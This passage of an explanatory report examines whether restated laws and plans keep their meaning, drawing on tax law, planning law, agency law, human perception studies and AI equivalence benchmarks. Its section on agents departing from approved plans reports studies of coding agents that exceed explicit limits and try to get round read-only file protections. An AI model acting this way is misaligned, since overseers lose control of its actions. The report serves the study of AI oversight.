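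This is a good argument that restyling can improve the rules, but it doesn't show that restyling preserves their meaning. It also assumes that judges can correct a mistake when a case comes before them. An overseer whose agent acts on a restatement immediately may have no chance to correct one. Cooper acknowledged that even a decade or two of experience might produce only impressions and anecdotes about whether the gains outweighed the harm.

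Kimble, writing two decades later, thinks the fears of unintended change are unwarranted. He reports that only a small number of the thousands of restyled provisions have needed adjustment, but gives no figure. New Zealand documented unintended changes better when it rewrote its income tax law. It asked people to report them and published many of the results.

### New Zealand's income tax rewrite

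New Zealand's income tax legislation dates from 1891, and by the 1990s a century of additions had made it hard to follow. Parliament rewrote it in four stages, reordering and renumbering the old law in 1994, rewriting the core provisions in 1996, and passing plain-language Acts in 2004 and 2007. The 2004 Act covered income, deductions and timing, and the 2007 Act, which ran to 2,800 pages, covered the rest. The tax department, Inland Revenue, explains in its *Introduction and summary of the act* that the aim was to state the underlying policy clearly and so make the law easier and cheaper to comply with. Independent studies generally found the 2004 provisions easier to read than the old ones.

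Both Acts included a schedule listing every change of outcome that Parliament intended. Most of these changes were minor and settled an ambiguity in the old law. Any other change of outcome was a mistake, and the government said it would promote an amendment to correct it. To reduce such mistakes, officials published drafts and consulted accountants and lawyers several times before the 2007 Act became law.

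Readers could use the old Act as a guide only if the new one was unclear or led to an absurd result. In *Panel statement RAP 002* (2007), the Rewrite Advisory Panel told taxpayers to follow an unambiguous provision even if it appeared to contain an unintended change. This is nearly the opposite of *Fourco*, where the old law governed although each new section was clear by itself. New Zealand's taxpayers could rely on the new text, but a drafting mistake remained law until Parliament corrected it.

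The United Kingdom's *Income Tax Act 2007*, a separate rewrite with the same name, treated intended changes more leniently. It preserved the continuity of the law except where the Act made a change, and it let taxpayers affected by such a change choose the old treatment for accounting periods that had already begun.

New Zealand gave the job of finding mistakes to the Rewrite Advisory Panel, which had advised on the rewrite since 1995. Its members came from the accountants' and lawyers' professional bodies, Inland Revenue and, by the time of the 2007 Act, the Treasury. Its chairs included Sir Ivor Richardson, a former president of the Court of Appeal. From 2004, anyone, including Inland Revenue, could report a suspected change.

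Submitters used the panel's form to give the old and new sections, their reading of each, and practical examples of the difference. Inland Revenue researched the point and sent the submitter its report, and the submitter had ten working days to reply. The panel then decided whether the law had changed by accident and recommended what to do, but the government made the final decision. It could restore the old rule, often retrospectively, or keep the new one. If it kept the new rule, taxpayers who had reasonably relied on the old law would have to pay any extra tax but would not face penalties, according to Inland Revenue's *Rewrite remedial items*.

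### One change upheld and one rejected

One upheld change concerned the income equalisation scheme, which lets farmers and some others deposit money from a good year and pay tax on it when they withdraw it. Under the 1994 Act, the deadline for a deposit was six months after the taxpayer's balance date, which is the last day of the accounting year. The 2004 Act changed the deadline to 30 September for everyone, which is six months after the standard balance date of 31 March.

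| Taxpayer's balance date | Deadline under the 1994 Act | Deadline under the 2004 Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | 30 June | 30 September |
| 31 March | 30 September | 30 September |
| 30 June | 31 December | 30 September |

Under the new wording, a farmer whose year ended in June lost three months, and one whose year ended in December gained three. A drafter who checked the wording against the standard balance date would have found no difference. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Amendments* describes how Parliament restored the old rule on the panel's recommendation, effective from the 2005–06 income year.

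Other upheld submissions also involved changes both for and against taxpayers. Inland Revenue's *Rewrite Advisory Panel remedials* describes a change that stopped a group of companies from using one member's tax loss to pay another's penalty. Another change let a company director backdate the withdrawal of a choice about the company's tax status.

The panel rejected submission 38, which was about a comma. The 2004 Act taxed certain sales of land after development work. Its list of that work ended with "roading", followed by a comma that the earlier law did not have. The submitter argued that this comma separated the listed items from the requirement that the work be customary in major projects. An owner who spent a significant amount on earthworks alone would then owe tax under the new Act, even if the work was nothing like a major project. The panel found no unintended change, so on its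 view the comma made no difference to that owner. It published the decision without reasons in Inland Revenue's *Summary of unintended legislative change submissions* (2006).

The panel did explain its answer to submission 10. The 1994 Act defined "person" to include companies, public authorities and unincorporated groups, and the 2004 Act dropped the definition. The submitter found this odd because the new Act used the word more than the old one. But a general statute on interpretation already defined "person", and the panel concluded that applying that definition gave the same outcome. Comparing only the two tax Acts would have raised a false alarm, much as moving a calculation into a helper function broke many valid proofs in Mandiga and Li's experiment.

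### What 176 submissions can show

By June 2014 the panel had dealt with 176 submissions and recommended that Parliament correct the law in response to about 80% of them, or roughly 140. It had also agreed to about 500 minor amendments, according to a statement by the revenue minister, Todd McClay, published by Scoop as *Job done for Rewrite Advisory Panel*. Together, the recommendations and minor amendments amount to about one correction for every four or five pages of the 2007 Act, although some concerned the 2004 Act.

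Specialist drafters therefore changed the law by accident many times, even though they were trying to preserve it and other specialists had checked their work. The people who reported problems were usually right that something needed fixing. But the 80% describes the quality of their reports, so it can't be used to work out how many provisions the drafters got right or wrong.

Not every correction restored the old law. Inland Revenue's *Remedial amendments* describes a rule for builders who sell land they have improved. Under the 1994 Act, the rule depended on whether the seller was in business as a builder when they acquired the land. The 2004 Act changed the test to whether they were in business as a builder when the improvements began. Officials had intended this change but left it off the schedule, so the correction added it to the schedule and kept the new rule. In other cases the panel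 found no unintended change but still recommended clearer wording. The 140 or so recommendations may therefore include fewer than 140 accidental changes.

Some of the "minor" amendments, however, fixed serious errors. Inland Revenue's *Drafting issues* lists hundreds of proposed amendments, many of them to cross-references and spelling. The items that the panel had classed as minor included a formula with 0.020 instead of 0.20, which made one of its terms ten times too small, and a condition with "and" instead of "or". A count that separates minor amendments from real changes of meaning would put both in the wrong group.

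The largest gap in the figures is the changes that nobody reported. People were most likely to notice a change that cost them money, and a taxpayer who gained from one had little reason to mention it. Inland Revenue could report those changes, but only if it noticed them.

Two independent searches would have allowed a rough estimate of the total number of changes. If two reviewers each found 50 changes and 25 were on both lists, each would have found half of the other's changes. This would suggest that each had found about half of all the changes, so the total would be about 100, with 25 still undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because both reviewers would tend to find the most obvious changes. The minister's totals don't allow even this calculation. When he announced in 2014 that the panel would close, he also arranged for Inland Revenue to handle any later reports.

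## When may a plan change and still count as the approved one?

Unlike the rewritten statutes in the last section, a revised plan is usually meant to change something, because a delivery is late, a test fails or someone finds a cheaper way to do the work. For example, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that shows the user a plan to approve or send back. If something unexpected happens during the work, the agent can revise the plan to account for what has changed since the approval. The revised plan is not equivalent to the approved one, so the useful question is whether the difference matters to what the overseer approved. Lawmakers have had to answer similar questions about buildings, medical trials and people who act on someone else's behalf.

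### Non-material changes to a building

In England and Wales, most building work needs planning permission from the local authority, and the developer must build what the permission describes. Section 96A of the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990* lets the authority alter a permission "if they are satisfied that the change is not material". The authority must consider the change "together with any previous changes made under this section" and compare the result with the permission "as originally granted".

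This fixed baseline makes it harder to reach a large change by small steps. If a permission allows a house eight metres high, ten successive requests for another ten centimetres would each look trivial compared with the previous height. But the tenth would bring the house to nine metres, and the authority has to consider the whole extra metre.

The Act doesn't define "material". The government's guidance, *Flexible options for planning permissions* (2014), explains that the same change may be material in one scheme and not in another. A new side window might be material if it overlooks a neighbour's garden, but not if it faces a railway embankment. Material changes need a different kind of application. A developer can apply to vary a permission's conditions, which creates a new permission alongside the old one, but a fundamental change needs a fresh application.

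Under the guidance, public consultation is unlikely to be necessary because the changes are non-material by definition. The applicant has to notify the owners of the affected land, but the authority may decide that a change is non-material without hearing from the neighbours, who suffer the consequences if it wrongly accepts the change. If the authority wrongly refuses, the applicant has no right of appeal and must make a planning application instead.

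A developer who departs from the plan without asking takes a larger risk, because doing so can end the approval for the rest of the plan. In 1967 a developer got permission for 401 houses in Snowdonia National Park, with a master plan showing where each would stand. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Hillside Parks Ltd v Snowdonia National Park Authority* (2022), developers had since built only 41 houses, none of them in line with the master plan. As Cornerstone Barristers' *Supreme Court considers the effect of development under successive permissions* (2022) explains, the court confirmed that a permission no longer authorizes further work once a developer has built something incompatible with it.

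### Substantial changes to a clinical trial

Under EU law, a change to an approved clinical trial needs its own approval if it is likely to have certain effects. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) defines a "substantial modification" as a change to an authorized trial that is "likely to have a substantial impact" on participants' safety or rights, or on "the reliability and robustness of the data". Article 15 requires approval before such a change is put into effect.

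Only substantial modifications need this approval, so the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, must first judge whether a change is substantial. When the sponsor applies, it must justify the change and describe how it could affect the evaluation of the results. A sponsor who wrongly treats a change as minor breaks the law, and the participants bear the physical risk.

Each approved modification becomes part of the baseline for the next one, because the definition covers changes made after the original authorization or after a decision on a later modification. Unlike section 96A, the definition doesn't require anyone to add up earlier small changes. Ten short delays to a follow-up visit might each seem minor but could together weaken the data.

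Adding a trial site or replacing a site's principal investigator always counts as a substantial change. The written plan may stay the same word for word, but different people will carry it out.

### What an agent may reasonably assume

An agent, in American law, is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. Agents often have to decide alone whether a change is acceptable. Section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of this law, gives the agent authority to take actions that the principal's words or conduct have "designated or implied". The authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as quoted in Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials. Both kinds of authority depend on what the agent "reasonably understands" when deciding how to act.

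Open Casebook gives the example of a request to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and the request would normally cover ordering the necessary parts, but it hardly covers opening a laboratory to invent better brakes.

The agent decides first, and a court may later decide whether the agent's understanding was reasonable. Section 2.01, reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), sets the baseline as what the agent could reasonably believe "at the time of taking action". That baseline can therefore include what the principal has said or done since the original request.

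If the agent's belief was reasonable but wrong, the principal bears the consequences. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered shingles for homeowners and opened the packages, which had contract terms printed on them. The court held that the homeowners were bound by those terms, because accepting them was incidental to buying the shingles.

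A principal may be liable even when the agent had no actual authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that it is enough if an outsider reasonably believed the agent was authorized, based on something the principal said or did. The principal can try to recover the loss from a human agent, but software has no money to pay damages, so an overseer who applies this test to an AI agent takes on most of the risk.

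### Where refinement falls short

The corresponding test from software is refinement, which accepts a new version only if it allows nothing the approved one ruled out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) applies a similar idea to an AI agent that runs laboratory experiments. A scientist approves the samples the agent may use, the objective, the method and a budget of injections into the instrument. The software checks every later submission against these limits, so the agent can revise its plan within them without further approval from the scientist.

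For many plans, refinement is too strict in some cases and too lax in others. If the approved start time is 10 p.m., an agent that starts at 10.05 violates the plan, though hardly anyone would care. Refinement can also allow a step whose effects the overseer would have refused. For example, a plan to copy files to a new server may not specify how. The plan then permits an agent to run fifty copying processes at once as well as one, but running fifty may slow down every other system and multiply the bill. If the agent copies the files through a shared folder, everyone who uses the folder can read them.

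A definition in *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is more forgiving of harmless extras but can miss the same side effects. Let A be the set of actions that the user's request authorizes, openly or by implication. An action x is overeager if

x ∉ A and (W ≠ ∅ or R ∩ S ≠ ∅),

where W is whatever the action changes, R is what it reads, and S is a list of sensitive locations, such as stored keys. An unauthorized look at an ordinary file doesn't count, because it changes nothing and reads nothing sensitive. But an action in A can never be overeager, whatever its effects.

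One remedy is to add cost, load and access to the behaviours that the test compares. But someone has to think of each one before approving the plan, and a plan can have more side effects than anyone will list. Under the planning and clinical-trial tests, people assess the effects of a particular change once someone has proposed it. This makes unexpected effects easier to consider, but it requires a judgement that a program can't make simply by comparing two sets.

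### Moving a database on a Tuesday

A firm supplies restaurants and takes orders only on weekdays. Its owner approves this plan for an AI agent: "Take a backup, then move the customer database to the new server this weekend." The agent proposes moving the database on Tuesday afternoon instead and keeping the backup with another cloud provider for two days. Ordering would stop for two hours, but the firm would lose no data.

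In the table, "yes" means that the existing approval would cover the change, so the agent could go ahead without asking again.

| Test | Move on Tuesday | Backup with another provider |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | No | Yes |
| Non-material change (section 96A) | Probably not | Probably not |
| Substantial modification (clinical trials) | Yes | No |
| Reasonable understanding (agency) | No | Depends on what the agent knows |

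Under refinement, the change to Tuesday is not acceptable because the plan specified the weekend. The backup is acceptable because the plan called for one and didn't say where to keep it. The backup would also have been ruled out if the list of behaviours had included who can hold customer data.

The clinical-trial test gives the opposite answers if customers take the place of participants. A two-hour pause in ordering doesn't threaten the customers' rights or the data. But a company that has never held their details would receive a copy, much as a new trial site brings in people the regulators haven't approved.

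Under section 96A the owner would decide, and would probably consider both changes material because the Tuesday move interrupts business and the backup requires trust in another company. Earlier changes would count too. If the owner had already agreed to postpone the move to early Monday morning, they would still compare Tuesday with the original weekend.

Under the agency test, the agent can't reasonably assume that Tuesday will do, because the owner named the weekend and is available to ask. The answer might be different if the old server began to fail on Tuesday and nobody answered the agent's messages. Principals often let agents decide details such as where to keep a backup. Using a provider that already stores the firm's other backups would probably be reasonable, unless the owner has said that customer details must stay with the current provider. If the agent has already signed up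 through the firm's account, the owner may have to pay the new provider whether or not the choice was reasonable.

A cautious overseer could require a change to pass all four tests before the agent goes ahead. In this case both changes would go back to the owner, who could answer in a minute. In a plan with hundreds of small changes, the agent might have to interrupt the owner so often that it would save them little work.

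### When AI agents depart from approved plans

Some users report that agents change an approved plan without telling them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints about how AI agents carried out delegated work. Of the 6,623 failures they identified, 763 (11.5%) were departures from the expected course of the work, including departures from plans that users had approved. One user complained, in the study's paraphrase, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else."

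These figures don't measure how often agents depart from approved plans. The category includes plans that the user expected but had not approved, and people tend to post about unusual or frustrating experiences. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit constraint in 38% of these episodes and had gone beyond the request in 10%, for instance by treating a question about code as permission to change it. In about nine in ten episodes, the only consequences for the developer were extra effort or lost trust.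 Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had exceeded an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalizing a software release without confirmation. The study leaves out departures that developers didn't notice or fixed without comment.

A departure from the approved plan can bother the user even when it succeeds. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) uses the term "delegation regret" for cases in which users accept that an agent acted competently but regret that it did so without explicit authorization.

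In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely agents keep to a plan, using 21,120 runs with four older models. The plans were supplied by the software, not approved by a user. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. Each run received separate scores for including the planned steps, doing them in order, and avoiding other kinds of step. The overall score is the cube root of the product of these three. An agent that did all four steps and no other kinds, but wrote the test before finding the relevant code, would score 1, ¾ and 1, or about 0.91 overall.

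The agents skipped, reordered and added steps. When the plan put the fix before the test, one model, Devstral-small, often wrote the test first anyway. Repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs. But some departures were useful. With no plan, the agents fixed some bugs they had failed to fix with the standard plan, in some cases because they no longer wasted time on a faulty test. The scores have the same weakness as refinement, since an agent could follow every step in order and still write a fix that deletes customer records.

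One reason for such departures is that the software may not enforce the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a design in which a planner writes the plan and passes it to a separate component, which can do something else.

Stating the limits explicitly seems to help agents stay within them. Qu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code harmless tasks, such as tidying a folder, with and without a statement of what the user had authorized. The agent took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it.

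In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), an AI model played the user and continued 100 real coding sessions. In one scenario, the user and the agent agree on a change and the user asks for it, but the file the agent has to edit turns out to be read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo counted these attempts as failures even if the user had said to go ahead, because the user said it before anyone knew the file was read-only.

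An agent might reasonably have thought the lock was a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped trying to get around the protection, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions.

In another scenario, the user only asked questions, and any edit to a file counted as a failure. A human checker reviewed ten of these sessions and disagreed with the AI judge about three. In all three, the agent had changed only comments or documents. The checker treated these changes as non-material, although the scoring rules made no such exception. Lim and Neo kept the strict rule. They estimate that only about 55% of the sessions the judge flagged would count as failures by the checker's standard, but this figure is rough because the sample was only ten sessions.

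## How well do people notice a changed meaning?

Many of the checks in the earlier sections work only if the person reading notices when the meaning has changed. For example, a client compares a back-translation with a request, a tax adviser compares a new Act with the old one, and a business owner decides whether Tuesday will do instead of the weekend.

No single experiment measures how well people notice a changed meaning, but several test parts of it. In some, people tried to work out what formal rules allowed. In others, experimenters secretly reversed a statement that someone had just agreed with, or asked many people to interpret the same contract.

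### Checking rules against a goal

Researchers who build robots and other autonomous systems often argue that people can check a system's behaviour by reading its formal specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". None had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

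Siu and colleagues tested 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 situations in a simulated game of capture the flag, where a team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into an opponent. For each situation, participants saw a map and a set of rules for the team, and decided whether the rules were valid (every plan that followed them would win), allowed a losing plan, or could not be satisfied by any plan.

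In the terms of the first section, valid rules are a refinement of the instruction "win the game" that the team can carry out. Suppose the rules require the team to avoid opponents for the first 20 steps and bring the flag home within 30. Many plans that follow these rules win, but a plan that runs into an opponent at step 25 follows them too, so the rules are invalid. A reader who pictures one sensible route home would probably approve them.

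Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but they also usually approved rules that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly approving a rule is the more dangerous kind of error for an overseer.

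Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees, which lead the reader through a series of yes-or-no questions. They tended to prefer the English, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain most of the errors, and an overseer who reads an English back-translation instead of the formula may still miss what the formula permits.

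People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. People who didn't were slightly more confident when right, though the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules were no longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

Siu and colleagues acknowledge that the 45% does not estimate how well people check real systems. The task was new to all the participants, who earned 67 cents for each correct answer but lost nothing for approving a bad plan. People with more practice and more at stake might do better.

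### Making people produce examples

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. In this version, a robot had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. The 55 participants each judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would have scored 50%.

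A control group only gave judgements, while everyone else first had to draw paths for the robot. They had to draw three paths that followed the rules and won before answering "valid", but only one that followed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For some of them, software also rejected any path that broke the rules.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement only | 62% | 20 minutes |
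| Drawing paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Most of the rise in the overall score, from 45% in the first experiment to 65% in the second, comes from having fewer answers to choose from. Participants scored 12 points above guessing in the first experiment and 15 in the second.

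The exercise may have directed people's attention to the wrong paths. Drawing three winning paths doesn't show that the rules are valid, because a single losing path among the others would make them invalid. People who approved invalid rules were more likely to have drawn paths that followed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but had not found a losing path.

One participant took a more promising approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software generate paths that barely satisfy the rules and show them to the reviewer. TiCoder's questions use a similar idea.

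Participants' tendency to approve is less certain than their low accuracy. In the follow-up, they did about as well on invalid rules as on valid ones, with no significant difference.

### Misreading "eventually" and "until"

Some errors come from the words themselves. Two computer scientists at Brown University attended a research talk in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes time as a series of steps. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students taking a logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, to learn how common such mistakes were.

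When translating a formula into English, students got 23% to 24% of their answers wrong in the two main rounds, and researchers got 15% wrong. Translating English into a formula was harder, with error rates of 47% for students and 28% for researchers. Participants wrote their own answers, so guessing would hardly have helped.

One question asked for a formula meaning that the red light comes on for exactly one step, which need not be the first. A researcher answered:

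eventually(Red and after(always(not Red)))

Here "after" means "in the next step". The formula therefore requires a step at which the light is on, followed by steps at which it is always off. Now suppose the light goes off, on, off, on, and then stays off for ever. It has been on twice, which the request rules out. But the formula accepts this sequence, because the light is on at the fourth step and never again. The formula is weaker than the request, since it says nothing about what happens before the last time the light is on. A correct version is:

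(not Red) until (Red and after(always(not Red)))

This keeps the light off until the single step when it is on. The mistake is natural because "eventually the light comes on, and then it stays off" sounds like it describes the first time the light comes on. Four of the researchers' answers and those of 15 students contained errors of this kind.

With "until", people can make the opposite mistake and miss part of the formula's meaning. In LTL, "Red until Blue" guarantees that the blue light will come on at some point, whereas in ordinary English "keep the records until the manager confirms" doesn't imply that the manager ever will. About half of the 57 students in one round overlooked the guarantee when they put formulas into English. An overseer may therefore take the back-translation "the red light stays on until the blue light comes on" to mean less than the formula does, even though it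 is accurate word for word.

Participants also judged whether one particular sequence of lights satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found much higher accuracy than in their own experiment. This may be partly because these participants had studied the logic and had only two answers to choose from. But judging a single case is also easier than judging every case a rule allows, which is another reason to show overseers specific cases.

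### Accepting the opposite of one's own view

People in the temporal logic experiments could see the rules. An overseer reading an agent's progress report may see only the agent's version of the plan and have to compare it with their memory of the original. Psychologists in Sweden have studied how easily people accept a false record of their own choices.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

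Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. When Johansson and colleagues also counted people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the figure was still no more than 26%. Many people gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features found only in the face they had not chosen. The researchers named this effect "choice blindness".

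Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran the same kind of test with written moral opinions, because people may not care much which of two strangers' faces they prefer. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. One statement was that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail and internet use "ought to be forbidden" as a way of fighting terrorism and international crime.

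The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard, revealing new wording underneath. "Forbidden" had become "permitted", but the participant's rating was still beside it. The experimenter asked participants to read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed, and explain their ratings. To prevent misunderstandings, the experimenter also summarized the participant's apparent view in a question, such as "so you do agree that …?"

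Participants noticed 47% of the reversed statements, including some that they reported only afterwards. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original view. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but 31% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale.

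Nobody asked participants to look for changes, so these percentages measure how often people notice a change without being warned, and they have no chance level for comparison. Some participants may have noticed a change and said nothing, but Hall and colleagues tried to make corrections easy and asked increasingly direct questions afterwards.

Similar results have come from other countries, and *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes the effect as replicated across a variety of domains. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) adapted another Swedish experiment, on political opinions, for Argentina before the 2015 presidential election, with new statements about the issues that divided Argentine voters. Face to face, 56 participants detected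 40% of 131 altered answers. Online, participants kept 55% of 4,848 altered answers when the survey let them make changes. Some of the online alterations were small, however, because the program moved each answer only a little past the middle of the scale.

Online participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they didn't ask to change the altered answers. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people can register a change without being aware of it. If so, an overseer's slight unease about a restatement could be a reason to look up the original.

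People who notice a change may blame themselves. In both the survey of moral opinions and the Argentine survey, those who spotted a reversal typically assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong answer, and almost nobody suspected a trick. An overseer who finds an unexpected condition in a plan might likewise conclude they had forgotten approving it.

These results don't show how often people would miss the change from "forbidden" to "permitted" with both versions in front of them, though it would probably be far less often. An overseer may also find their own instruction easier to remember than one of a dozen survey statements. The results are most relevant when the overseer sees only the new version. An easy remedy in that case is to keep the approved text and show it beside every restatement.

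### Assuming that others read the text the same way

Showing both texts does not help if the overseer and the judge understand the same words differently. In an 1864 English case, a buyer and a seller had agreed on a shipment of cotton from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships with that name were making the voyage, and the buyer successfully argued that each side had meant a different one. The two sides could have compared their copies of the contract word by word without finding the problem.

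Readers may also fail to realize that a word can be read in more than one way. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson tested this in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (2008) with 120 members of the public and 64 American judges. Each person read about one of two insurance claims. In one, workers who tested sandblasting equipment developed a lung disease from breathing in contaminated sand, and the question was whether "pollution" had caused the injury. In the other, an explosion at a building site shook and damaged a nearby house, and the question was whether "earth movement" had caused the damage.

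After answering, participants estimated how many of 100 people like them would give the same answer. The judges made separate estimates for judges and for the public. The table gives their estimates for other judges.

| Readers and disputed term | Answered "yes" | Agreement they expected | Answered "no" | Agreement they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, "pollution" | 45% | 61% | 42% | 63% |
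| Public, "earth movement" | 40% | 67% | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, "pollution" | 12% | 70% | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, "earth movement" | 23% | 71% | 71% | 73% |

The remaining participants couldn't decide. The public split almost evenly on both terms, but people on each side thought most others agreed with them. For half of the public, "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer did not. Which meaning "yes" had made no significant difference, so sympathy for one side doesn't explain the results.

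The judges agreed with each other more often, and the majority on "earth movement" estimated almost exactly how many others agreed with them. But judges in the minority expected about as much agreement as those in the majority. The four of 33 judges who thought the sand counted as pollution expected, on average, that 70% of their colleagues would agree. So a reader's sense that everyone would read a text the same way is poor evidence that they would.

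This matters in court because an American judge who finds a contract's wording clear will usually not consider outside evidence that contradicts it. A judge who misses an ambiguity may never hear evidence of what the parties meant.

A larger study, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation* (Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues, 2023), tested 25 insurance terms with 1,380 people. One policy covered "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". Strong winds then drove waves into a house and damaged its roof, so readers had to decide whether "from" included damage that the wind caused indirectly. In cases like this one, which were designed to be controversial, people overestimated the share of others who agreed with them by an average of 15 percentage points.

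The size of the error varied widely between cases, and when nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes slightly underestimated the agreement. Waldon and colleagues had written some cases to fall clearly outside the policy, but only 72% of answers to these were "no". The researchers suggest that they probably showed some false consensus themselves. People disagreed even though the policies defined or explained their terms, so adding a definition to a plan won't necessarily settle how people read it.

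Warning people about false consensus bias may not help either. Solan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students who had learned about the bias still overestimated how many others shared their answers. They advise judges to treat disagreement among other courts as evidence that a term is ambiguous. Similarly, an overseer and a second person could each apply the restatement to a few cases before comparing answers.

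### Reading both texts side by side

None of these experiments gave people an approved text and a restatement and asked them to find planted changes. Greenman and colleagues list whether people can judge if two formulas are equivalent as one of their questions for future work. Hall and Eiers planted changes in their dialysis requirements, but to test a solver, not people.

There is some indirect evidence. New Zealand's specialists could compare the new tax Acts with the old ones before Parliament passed them, but the law later needed about 140 corrections, not counting minor ones. In the TiCoder study, programmers compared five programs with a task description, without any questions to help them, and were right 40% of the time. Random guessing among the six possible answers (one of the five programs, or none) would have been right about 17% of the time.

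A reader who has both texts in view at least doesn't have to remember the original. Software can also highlight every word that differs, which would make a change from "forbidden" to "permitted" hard to miss. Highlighting is less useful when a restatement rewords nearly every sentence, because almost everything is highlighted.

A reader can also notice a change without understanding its effect. Anyone comparing the two versions of the record-deletion rule from the first section would see that "unless" and "once" had changed places. To understand why this matters, they would have to think of a record under legal hold and work out what would happen to it under each version. Participants in the temporal-logic experiments found this kind of reasoning hard even with the rules in front of them.

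A direct test would need to include both faithful rewordings and ones that change the meaning, and to report false acceptances and false alarms separately. Otherwise a reviewer who approved everything could look competent, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a single one is. For restatements, the overseer would see two versions, one with a known error, and choose the one that keeps the approved meaning, so they couldn't simply approve whatever was on the screen.

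## How well do AI models notice a changed meaning?

Developers increasingly ask AI models to judge restatements, because a model can compare far more pairs of texts than a person can. As with human judges, a single accuracy figure may not show how often the model accepts restatements that change the meaning or rejects ones that keep it.

Some earlier tests used computer programs, because researchers can often establish whether two programs behave alike without relying on opinion. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 2,400 pairs of programs, asking for a yes-or-no verdict on whether each pair was equivalent. Half the pairs were, so guessing would have scored 50%. The best model overall, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 78.0%.

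| How the two programs differ | Average of 17 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 76.4% | 91.5% |
| Different solutions to the same problem | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Different solutions, with renamed variables | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Processor instructions rewritten for speed | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Graphics-chip code reorganized for speed | 52.4% | 62.3% |
| Removed lines that may or may not matter | 47.9% | 68.8% |

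The models tended to classify heavily restructured programs as different even when they were equivalent. On the graphics-chip pairs, o3-mini correctly classified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones, and o1-mini correctly classified 2.5% of the equivalent ones.

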